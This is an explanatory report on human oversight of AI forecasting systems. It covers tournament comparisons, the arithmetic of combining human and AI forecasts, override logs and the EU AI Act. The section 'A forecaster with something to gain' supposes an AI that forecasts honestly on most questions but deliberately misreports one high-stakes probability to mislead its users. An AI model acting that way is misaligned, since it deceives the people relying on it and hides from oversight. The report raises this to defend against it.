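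Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their usual method. Some "market questions", such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are easy to answer from a database. One older model's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so a good score on market questions may reflect the market's skill.

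The first objection doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the professionals forecast live and could talk to one another. Good Judgment says those professionals lead the AI "by a large margin", which was true until mid-2025 but not in either season of 2026. The company's other evidence is a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI had dipped below 90%. When an event happens, having forecast it at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.013, so the comparison is weak evidence of better judgment.

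In the third comparison, the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually. An AI came third in spring 2026, and AI systems took the top two places in the summer cup, which ended in September. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Finishing first in a large field takes luck as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, despite de Neufville's work with one of the companies that did well.

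The three comparisons make it likely that the best AI systems now forecast short-term public questions about as well as the best human forecasters. Very few organizations employ forecasters that good, so an AI that matches a team of professionals probably forecasts much better than the analyst or manager who has to check its work. A test of human oversight should therefore use the people who will do the overseeing.

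### Whether people improve the AI's forecast

Combining the forecasts of two equally good forecasters can be more accurate than using either alone if they make different mistakes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Metaculus's data would allow a direct test, since professionals and AI systems forecast the same questions separately. A search found no published test that combined professionals' forecasts with those of current AI systems, so there are no figures to report on how to weight the two or how much accuracy would improve.

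The head-to-head scores allow a rough estimate of the gain from averaging the bots' and professionals' forecasts. Let *d* be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. On a yes/no question, a simple average of the two forecasts scores at most 100 × *d*²/8 points above the midpoint of their separate scores.

In spring, the 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions implies that *d* was typically about 0.18, so averaging the forecasts would have gained at most 0.4 points over the midpoint of the two teams' scores. That midpoint was 0.6 points behind the professionals, so the combined forecast would have finished slightly behind them and up to one point ahead of the bots. One point is the difference between giving 70% and 70.7% to what happened. If the summer season also had about 100 questions, *d* was typically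 about 0.32, and averaging could have beaten both teams by about a point.

This calculation treats every question as yes/no, and a weighted or extremized combination might have done better. Even so, ten professionals would probably have added little to ten good bots, because the two teams' forecasts were similar on most questions.

The cost of adding people also matters when the gain is this small. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one commercial system for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes, for $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Averaging forecasts that close together changes almost nothing. Alexander later estimated that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

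Combining human and AI forecasts helped more in tests where the AI was weaker. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone.

Tiwari and colleagues give fuller figures, which the table converts to the 0-to-2 scale.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.189 |
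| Best combination of language models | 0.175 |
| Existing forecast (market, crowd or statistical model) | 0.151 |
| Existing forecast and language models combined | 0.146 |

Adding the language models improved the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval: 1.80% to 4.90%). The existing forecasts improved on the best combination of language models by 16%. On 1,173 later questions, the gain from adding the models was similar, but its confidence interval included zero.

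Neither percentage applies to today's much stronger systems. The more useful result is that a clearly worse forecaster improved a better one, so a person who forecasts somewhat worse than an AI might still improve its forecasts.

A person can forecast worse than the AI and still improve the combined forecast, but how much worse depends on how far their errors overlap with the AI's. Using the error model from the section on weighting, the table gives the weight on the person's forecast that minimizes the combined error.

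| Typical size of the person's errors | Correlation of 0.3 with the AI's errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% larger | 34% | 24% | 0% |
| 50% larger | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Twice as large | 11% | 0% | 0% |

If the errors of an AI and an equally accurate professional have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts gives an error variance 20% lower than the AI's alone. If the person's errors are 50% larger than the AI's and the correlation is the same, even the best weighting lowers it by less than 1%. The fact that AI forecasts as well as professionals therefore doesn't justify giving half the weight to an ordinary reviewer.

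No one seems to have published this correlation for current AI systems. Berger and colleagues provide a partial substitute, using ForecastBench data to compare 500 members of the public with a leading model from mid-2024 on 422 questions. Their tiebreaker rule was right 4.5 percentage points more often than a three-person majority, and it also beat majorities of 15. As in their other datasets, the rule was right less often than the model alone.

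The gap in accuracy was the cause more than shared mistakes were. In five of their six datasets, including both forecasting ones, people agreed with one another more than with the machine, even after allowing for how often each was right. The machine's answers contained information that the people's lacked. But when the machine and a person disagreed, the machine was more likely to be right, and letting a second person decide between them lost some of the machine's advantage in accuracy.

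### Giving forecasters an AI assistant

People can average their forecasts with an AI's, or they can question the AI before deciding on a forecast, which is probably closer to how most people use it. The main randomized trial of this second method is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues.

In one study, 991 people forecast six questions, each with access to one of three randomly assigned AI assistants. The first was an advanced model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. The second used the same kind of model but was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third, given to the control group, was an older, weaker model that would not give numerical forecasts.

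People with either advanced assistant were 24–28% more accurate than the control group. One question with extreme results affected the comparison between the two assistants. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

The trial can't show that people filtered out the flawed assistant's bad advice. An overconfident model may still supply relevant facts, help someone organize their thinking or give a probability on the right side of 50%, and any of these would help a person who started with a poor forecast. With only six questions, overconfidence may also have done less harm than it usually would. If an organization's staff do better with an AI assistant, that doesn't prove they would notice if the assistant were faulty.

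The larger limitation for oversight is the control group, because the trial measured how much AI helped people, not whether people improved on the AI's own forecasts. The models are also several generations old. A person who copied every forecast from a current system would probably show a larger gain than any in the trial, without improving on the system's forecasts at all.

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) studied the reverse arrangement, in which an AI sees human forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast questions from a Metaculus tournament, then saw the human crowd's median and could revise. Seeing the median made them 17–28% more accurate, but averaging the model's forecast with the human median worked better than letting the model decide how much to revise.

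Tiwari and colleagues found something similar with newer models. Adjusting the market or crowd forecast toward the model's by the best amount improved the Brier score by 0.0031 when the model hadn't seen that forecast, but by only 0.0014 when it had. The model's forecast was closer to the market's or crowd's in the second case, so it had less to add.

People in IARPA's first trial gave 86% of the weight to their own prior view, whereas a model that has seen the market price may repeat it almost exactly. Neither is a good way to combine two forecasts. If the person and the model each make a forecast before seeing the other's, the two can be averaged without relying on either to decide how far to move.

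### The wider dispute about human–AI teams

The broadest evidence on human–AI teams comes from outside forecasting. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

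The meta-analysis found two patterns behind that average. Human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that required a decision, while results were much better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Adding the AI helped when people were the better partner, but adding people hurt when the AI was better. Checking a forecast is a decision task, and the AI is now likely to be the better partner in most organizations, so human oversight of AI forecasts fits both conditions under which the meta-analysis found losses.

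In October 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* announced a reanalysis and described the earlier verdict as too pessimistic. According to the reanalysis, people new to an AI system can't know when it tends to be wrong until they have worked with it for a while and learned how its answers turned out. An experiment that averages people's first attempts with their later ones, or never gives them the correct answers, would therefore understate what an experienced team can do.

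This is plausible, and it fits IARPA's second trial, in which people's accuracy improved after a 30-minute course. But learning from experience is hard in forecasting. SAGE's questions stayed open for 87 days on average, so someone who misjudged the machine in April might not find out until July. By then they may have repeated the mistake many times, or the organization may have replaced the model. Even after the question resolves, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 80%.

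The reanalysis also leaves the meta-analysis's warning about unequal partners in place. Someone who learns perfectly when to trust a much better AI forecaster will mostly leave its forecasts alone, which would bring the team up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, the person needs information or insight that it lacks, and must recognize which parts of their own view are new.

### Counting the same evidence twice

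People can also go wrong by taking an AI's answer as fresh support for their own, without realizing how much of the AI's information they already have. Dingwen Kong, Daniel Huttenlocher and colleagues at MIT and Northwestern University call this "correlation neglect" in research described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (November 2026).

Suppose an event starts at 50%, and a newspaper article makes it reasonable to think 70%. An analyst reads the article and forecasts 70%. The AI has read the same article and no other relevant evidence, and also forecasts 70%. The right forecast is still 70%, because both forecasts rest on the same article. But an analyst who treats the AI as an independent source will count the article twice. The article moved the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, or about 2.33:1. Applying that change again gives 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44:1, or 84%.

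| How the analyst treats the AI's 70% | Final forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As the same evidence | 70% | 0.42 |
| As half as strong as new evidence | 78% | 0.43 |
| As new evidence | 84% | 0.46 |
| As two new pieces of evidence | 93% | 0.52 |

The analyst and the AI would each have scored 0.42 alone. Together they score a worse 0.46, although neither misread the article. The last row shows one way a more capable AI could worsen the result. If the analyst respects the AI enough to count its agreement double, the forecast rises to 93% and scores worse than an even guess.

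Kong and colleagues find the same pattern in their mathematical framework. When people and the AI share a lot of evidence and people neglect this overlap, the team does worse than either member alone, and the loss grows with the AI's ability. Trusting the AI somewhat too little can help, as in the table's second row, because it partly cancels the error of neglecting the overlap. The framework shows how the harm arises, but the size of the harm among working forecasters depends on how strongly they neglect shared evidence, and the calculation above assumes a value for that.

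Partial overlap is more common. Suppose the AI has read the article and also a court filing that the analyst missed, and says 80%. If it has weighed both correctly, 80% is the right forecast, and the AI alone has an expected score of 0.32. An analyst who multiplies the AI's odds by their own gets 90% and an expected score of 0.34, which is no better than their original 70%. A simple average gives 75% and an expected score of 0.325. The average gives the filing too little weight, but this raises the expected score much less than counting the article twice does.

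Averaging two forecasts is generally safer because the average can never be more extreme than both of them. Extremizing the average afterward, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%, removes that protection.

The overlap is probably growing. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If an analyst uses one AI for research and reviews a forecast from another, both AIs may have summarized the same few articles. AI systems can also share sources with the market. In the *Financial Times* comparison that Good Judgment describes, the AI "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one interest-rate forecast, according to its own explanation. Agreement between that forecast and the market price would have given a reviewer little independent confirmation.

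Agreement with an AI should raise a reviewer's confidence only to the extent that the AI had different evidence, which the reviewer can check by reading its sources. An organization can also look in its records for cases where the reviewer and the AI began with similar forecasts. If the reviewer's final forecast was usually more extreme than either initial forecast, and the outcomes don't justify it, the reviewer is probably counting the same evidence twice.

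### Where people may still know more

People could still add a great deal on questions unlike those in the tournaments. The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* says that AI does worse than people where problems are complex and data are sparse. That generalization is less safe now that an AI has outranked superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, but in some narrower areas the evidence still favors people, or there is no evidence.

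Conditional questions are one area where people can still add to AI forecasts. Someone choosing between policies needs to know how likely an outcome is under each one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark is in preparation.

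Causal questions are harder still, and no one can score them directly. For example, a recession may be more likely in years when a certain party wins because a weak economy helped it win. An accurate conditional forecast would reflect that link without showing the effect of the party's policies. The institute is testing AI on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, but the results are not in yet. No tournament has shown that reviewers can stop checking whether an AI has confused a cause with a warning sign.

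De Neufville notes that AI forecasters sometimes can't read web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and can miss connections that others would make. The first problem is easy for a reviewer to catch and for an engineer to fix. People have a more lasting advantage when they know something that was never public. An official who has just left a negotiation may know that the two sides are further apart than the press believes, and the AI can't find this by searching, so the official has to supply it.

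People and AI make the same mistakes on some questions. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize math problems before the end of the year, and it had solved one by November. A forecast of 5% scored 1.81 on that question, and adding a human forecaster who also said 5% would not have changed the score.

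## Setting up human oversight of AI forecasts

None of the trials tested a complete procedure for overseeing AI forecasts, so an organization has to build one from steps that have different amounts of evidence behind them. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the step's effect, "inferred" means the step follows from related results or from arithmetic, and "untested" means the step only seems sensible so far.

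| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the person's forecast before showing the AI's | Tested on other tasks | Experiments in which people made a judgment before seeing an algorithm's |
| 2. Show the AI's track record on similar questions | Inferred | Laboratory studies of trust |
| 3. Check the input data | Inferred | Bad data caused most of SAGE's poor machine forecasts |
| 4. Average the two forecasts by default | Tested for crowds, inferred for one reviewer | Epidemic forecasts and the arithmetic of averaging |
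| 5. Allow an override only with a stated reason | Untested | People's changes helped in experiments when they knew something the model didn't |
| 6. Keep the AI's original forecast and score both | Tested as a way to measure overrides | Studies of companies' demand forecasts |
| 7. Review the record and change who may override | Untested | A simulation in which dropping weak forecasters improved a crowd's average |

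*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites the evidence for step 1, which comes from outside forecasting tournaments. In IARPA's trials, people saw the machine forecast before they answered. Writing down a forecast first also gives the organization an independent number to average with the AI's. Harford (2026) says in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires, which people miss if they only read a finished number.

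Checking a language-model forecaster's input data mostly means checking what the system read. The reviewer should be able to see which sources it used, how old they are and which pages it failed to open. Some of these checks need outside help. De Neufville reports that, for one question, an AI forecaster interpreted Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. Few reviewers could verify that interpretation without a translator.

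The default average can give the reviewer's forecast and the AI's different weights. In the previous section, the best weight for a reviewer whose errors are 50% larger than the AI's ranged from zero to 23%, so a starting weight of 20% is a guess near the high end of that range. The organization can replace it with a calculated weight once it has enough results.

Step 5 is easy to satisfy on paper, because people can nearly always think of a reason. Green treats written justifications and a supervisor's approval as ideas that researchers still need to evaluate. Alexander gives a candid example of a weak reason. Two AI forecasters gave 1% and 2.2% as the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. Alexander's movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good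 at.

That might be true, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters did. But the doubt is about a type of question and isn't based on any fact about the treaty, so reviewers could use it to reject any forecast of an unusual event that they don't like. Before reviewers see the AI's forecasts, an organization could ask them to name the types of question on which they distrust it, and then apply the same rule to every question of that type.

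### A small override log

Suppose a reviewer changes eight of an AI's forecasts in three months, and the organization keeps both the AI's original number and the reviewer's revised one for each. The entries below are invented.

| Event | AI | Reviewer | Happened? | AI's Brier score | Reviewer's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank raises rates | 70% | 85% | Yes | 0.180 | 0.045 |
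| Ceasefire lasts a month | 30% | 15% | No | 0.180 | 0.045 |
| Strike closes a port | 25% | 10% | No | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| Parliament passes the budget on time | 75% | 90% | Yes | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| Oil ends the month above $80 | 60% | 75% | Yes | 0.320 | 0.125 |
| President vetoes a bill | 35% | 15% | Yes | 0.845 | 1.445 |
| Minister resigns | 20% | 5% | No | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| Government postpones an election | 30% | 5% | Yes | 0.980 | 1.805 |
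| Average | | | | 0.354 | 0.439 |

On average, the reviewer's forecasts scored 24% worse than the AI's, even though the reviewer moved the forecast in the right direction six times out of eight. The six good changes improved the total score by 0.75, but the two bad ones worsened it by 1.43. Because most of the changes were good, the reviewer would probably remember the quarter as successful.

Every change in the log moved the forecast further from 50%, so the reviewer agreed with the AI about which outcome was more likely but was more confident in it. If the reasons in the log mostly repeat facts from the AI's own sources, the reviewer is probably counting the same evidence twice.

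Giving the reviewer's forecasts a weight of 20% would have produced an average score of 0.362, and weighting the reviewer and the AI equally would have produced 0.382. Both are worse than using the AI's forecasts unchanged, but much better than using the reviewer's. For these eight questions, the formula for λ from the section on human attention gives −0.21, which means the reviewer's forecasts should have been given no weight.

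However, eight questions are far too few to judge the reviewer. If the election had gone ahead on time, the reviewer would have finished with the better average score, 0.214 against the AI's 0.254. If the results of later overrides varied as much as these, the organization would need about 90 of them to show that a loss of this size was more than bad luck. Until then, it would be reasonable to keep the reviewer's weight low and ask a second person to approve large changes, but not to conclude that the reviewer is bad at the job.

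The log should also include the questions on which the reviewer accepted the AI's forecast, because a list of overrides can't show how often the reviewer missed a bad forecast. If the reviewer records a forecast on every question, the organization can compare the reviewer's forecasts with the AI's on all of them and calculate the weight from much more data.

Even an expert on forecasting can make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm* (Collins, 2018) quotes an interview in which Tetlock describes entering the second year of the ACE tournament with access to the project's best aggregation algorithm. He often followed it but frequently adjusted its numbers. Copying the algorithm would have placed him second among the superforecasters, but with his adjustments he finished about 35th. The algorithm combined human forecasts, so the result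 doesn't show that machines forecast better than people. This is one person's recollection, but it matches the studies of overrides in demand forecasting.

How managers use the log may affect what reviewers put in it. Samotin and colleagues note that many intelligence analysts reportedly worry that probability estimates will count too heavily in performance reviews. A reviewer with that worry might stop overriding the AI altogether, even when it is plainly wrong. Managers might reduce this risk by using the log to set weights and permissions but not to decide pay or promotion, though no one has tested that either.

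### Questions that a tournament can't score well

A good record on one set of questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on another, and some of the forecasts that most need oversight are also the hardest to score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the US administration that took office in 2025, criticizes IARPA's tournaments for favoring questions that were easy to write and resolve over those that mattered most for policy.

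It takes many questions to identify the better forecaster of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 4% a year, and one forecaster says 4% while another says 1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0018, so it would take roughly 680 independent questions to tell them apart reliably. After 20 questions, there is a 44% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case the worse forecaster, who said 1%, has the better score.

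The difference between two forecasts can change a decision. If a flood defense costs $1 million a year and would prevent $50 million in damage, it is worth paying for when the annual chance of a flood is above 2%, so forecasts on either side of 2% lead to opposite decisions. For such questions, a reviewer should examine how the AI chose its comparable past cases and what it assumed, because a mistake will not show up in the scores in time.

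Another gap is that a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Suppose an AI gives a 20% chance of unrest under one policy and 40% under another, so the government picks the first. Only the 20% forecast can then be scored. If that forecast was accurate but the real risk under the rejected policy was 10%, the forecasts led to the worse choice, and reviewers won't be able to tell from the log. An organization could compare regions that adopted different policies, but such regions are rarely alike in every other respect.

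Alexander describes a way to turn conditional forecasts into something closer to causal ones. The AI forecasts every combination of the relevant background conditions, then compares cases that differ only in the policy. At least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for any reviewer to study, so oversight would have to focus on which conditions the system included and on a sample of the results.

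Long-range questions resolve too late to guide anyone. *Long range subjective probability* notes that many scholars expect predictability to fall, often steeply, as small errors compound over time. It describes Tetlock's earlier geopolitical exercises, which looked one to five years ahead, as a test between radical skeptics and people with more moderate hopes for forecasting. By comparison, a typical SAGE question stayed open for 87 days.

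An overseer can ask an AI to forecast intermediate steps. The AI that gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040 based its number on several things that would have to happen first, including large clinical trials and regulatory approval. The overseer could ask for the chance that such a trial will begin by 2030, then score that forecast. This would test the early part of the AI's reasoning, but the AI could still be wrong about later steps, such as whether people would use the product.

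A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a prison riot at 60%, the authorities send more guards, and no riot follows. The AI gets a poor score of 0.72, while a reviewer who had said 10% gets 0.02, even if the AI's warning was correct and prevented the riot. A forecast can also make an event more likely, as when a published forecast of a bank failure leads depositors to withdraw their money.

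The log should therefore record whether anyone acted on a forecast, and the organization should score the questions where someone did separately. The organization can also ask for two forecasts, one assuming that the authorities do nothing and one assuming that they respond. Harford also worries that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems, and quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's warning that the surest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there.

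### A forecaster with something to gain

An AI system might have a stake in what people do with its forecasts. IARPA's time-series models had bad data and simple assumptions, but they had no such stake. A company could train its system to understate the risks of the company's products, or an AI agent could be asked to forecast the success of a project it is running. An organization that judges such a system by its average score could easily miss the problem.

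Suppose an AI forecasts honestly on 199 questions and misleads on one, where it believes the event has a 60% chance but reports 5%. If the 60% is right, the false report worsens the expected score on that question by about 0.6, but worsens the average over all 200 questions by only 0.003. With a typical spread of scores, chance alone would move the average by about 0.02. The system would keep its excellent record and could use it to mislead people on the question that mattered most.

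The averaging rule offers little protection here. If a reviewer independently says 60% and receives a weight of 20%, the combined forecast is 16%, compared with 33% under an equal average. Giving the reviewer a low weight improves accuracy when the AI is honest but leaves most of the false forecast in place when it isn't. It therefore seems sensible to investigate any very large gap on a high-stakes question, and to wait until someone has explained it before using any average.

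The investigation should use evidence that the AI didn't select. A second system from another company can help if it works from different sources, and so can an expert who hasn't seen the first forecast. It is also sensible not to ask a system to forecast events in which it or its developer has a clear interest. These precautions are untested because none of the tournaments included a machine that was trying to mislead its users.

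### Accuracy, accountability and the power to stop

Human oversight can mean improving the AI's probability estimates, taking responsibility for the decisions based on them, or stopping a system that has gone wrong. Much of the disagreement about oversight comes from treating these jobs as one. The override log measures only whether a person improves the estimates.

In the flood example, an official could accept the AI's 4% unchanged and remain fully responsible for deciding whether to build the defense. That decision depends on costs, on who would be harmed and on how much risk the public will tolerate. As de Neufville argues, people making it need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely, and a single probability doesn't include that information.

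Stopping a system requires authority and a quick way to act, but not great forecasting skill. A reviewer whose changes usually make forecasts worse may still notice that the AI has relied on a forged document or answered the wrong question. An organization that stops someone from changing probabilities should therefore still let them halt the system. It can run drills to measure how long staff take to stop the AI and return to an older method.

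In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock argue that people should stay in charge because geopolitical data are hard to quantify, it is often unclear which past cases are comparable, and a missed forecast could contribute to mass casualties. They doubt that people will give up control to algorithms anytime soon, but they expect algorithms to improve accuracy greatly, both by combining people's forecasts and by making their own.

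Part of this argument is weaker now than when it was made. In the interview that Collins quotes, Tetlock found it hard to imagine machines making much progress on unusual questions, such as whether an autopsy on Yasser Arafat would find polonium, because statistical models for them were so difficult to build. Language-model forecasters can now research such questions and roughly match professionals on many of them. The argument from high stakes is stronger because it doesn't depend on who forecasts more accurately. When a mistake could kill thousands of people, there is a strong case that someone with legitimate authority should decide what risk to accept.

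Green objects that putting a person in charge often protects no one. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared the assumptions behind them with evidence about how people behave. People often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it, they often make the result worse. The policies can therefore create a false sense of security. They make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and they shift the blame for errors to frontline staff.

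Green would replace this with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. For a forecasting system, the evidence could come from keeping the override log for several months before anyone relies on the reviewers.

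The evidence from forecasting fits Green's account of human reviewers fairly well, although people in IARPA's first trial gave the machine little weight. Public review would be harder for a classified forecast of a coup than for a system that helps decide who receives benefits. A cleared inspector general or legislative committee might be the closest substitute.

Others would let the more accurate forecaster decide. The best argument for this is that mistaken overrides also harm people. If an AI correctly predicts a famine and an official lowers the estimate on a hunch, the people who go without food are as badly off as if the AI had made the error. Alexander thinks it is foolish to doubt AI superforecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and expects well-run institutions to hand over some of their strategic thinking to AI if the systems keep improving. Alexander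 is much less sure about long-term, society-wide or very strange events.

This argument is convincing for estimating probabilities on familiar types of question, where a long record shows that the AI is better. It is weaker for decisions. Two governments could agree that a flood has a 4% chance of happening and reasonably respond differently, because one has more urgent uses for the money. An organization can therefore leave the AI's forecast unchanged while a named person decides what to do about it. The positions conflict when software acts on a forecast automatically, or when the AI has no relevant record.

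### What the EU AI Act requires

Human oversight will also be a legal duty for some systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behavior
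- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output ("automation bias")
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, border control and asylum.

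The article warns about relying on AI too much but doesn't mention overriding it too often, and it doesn't require anyone to measure whether overrides improve results. An organization could meet much of the list by giving its staff training, clear explanations and a stop button, even if its reviewers kept making the forecasts worse. The duty is more about accountability and the power to stop the system than about accuracy, so an organization that cares about accuracy would still need its own log.

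Developers and users of these systems have more time than the original law gave them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas of use and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators hurried the change through so it would take effect before the original date of August 2, 2026.

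Most of the tournaments' forecasts would probably fall outside these rules. The listed areas include credit, employment and law enforcement, so a system that predicts whether a person will repay a loan is likely to count as high-risk, but one that predicts the price of oil is not. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European intelligence agency that ran its own version of IARPA's competition would have no duty under Article 14.

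### How US agencies used forecasting platforms

US agencies have had more trouble keeping forecasting platforms running than building accurate ones. The prediction market on the government's classified network collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and in a later analysis these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. As Samotin and colleagues recount, the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, at first took responsibility for using the results but then handed the program back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a mature system was outside its research mandate, and funding ran out in 2020.

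Analysts rarely cited the market in finished reports, and ACE had even less influence. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from its polls in finished intelligence. Forty-eight percent of interviewees said that people's limited knowledge of the platforms' accuracy had been a barrier.

Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the National Intelligence Council would again pilot a crowdsourced forecasting platform. The center blamed bureaucratic obstacles for the failure of earlier efforts, which it contrasted with the United Kingdom's success.

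Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started a public crowd forecasting platform called Foretell, which the University of Maryland then ran as INFER. Tiwari and colleagues later combined INFER's forecasts with those of language models. RAND (2024) announced that the platform had become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which would combine forecasts from RAND's analysts and an outside community to support policy analysis. RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions over seven seasons. The program has since ended, and the platform no longer accepts forecasts.

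The Federation of American Scientists had named RAND's program as a possible home for a new government effort. In a memo, it proposed that officials who would use the forecasts should help write the questions, that regular intelligence briefings should include the results, and that someone should review how the forecasts affected decisions. These proposals address the weaknesses Samotin's interviewees described, but they need an agency willing to keep paying for the work after the research program ends. An organization that sets up an override log should likewise decide in advance who will maintain it and which decision-maker must read it.
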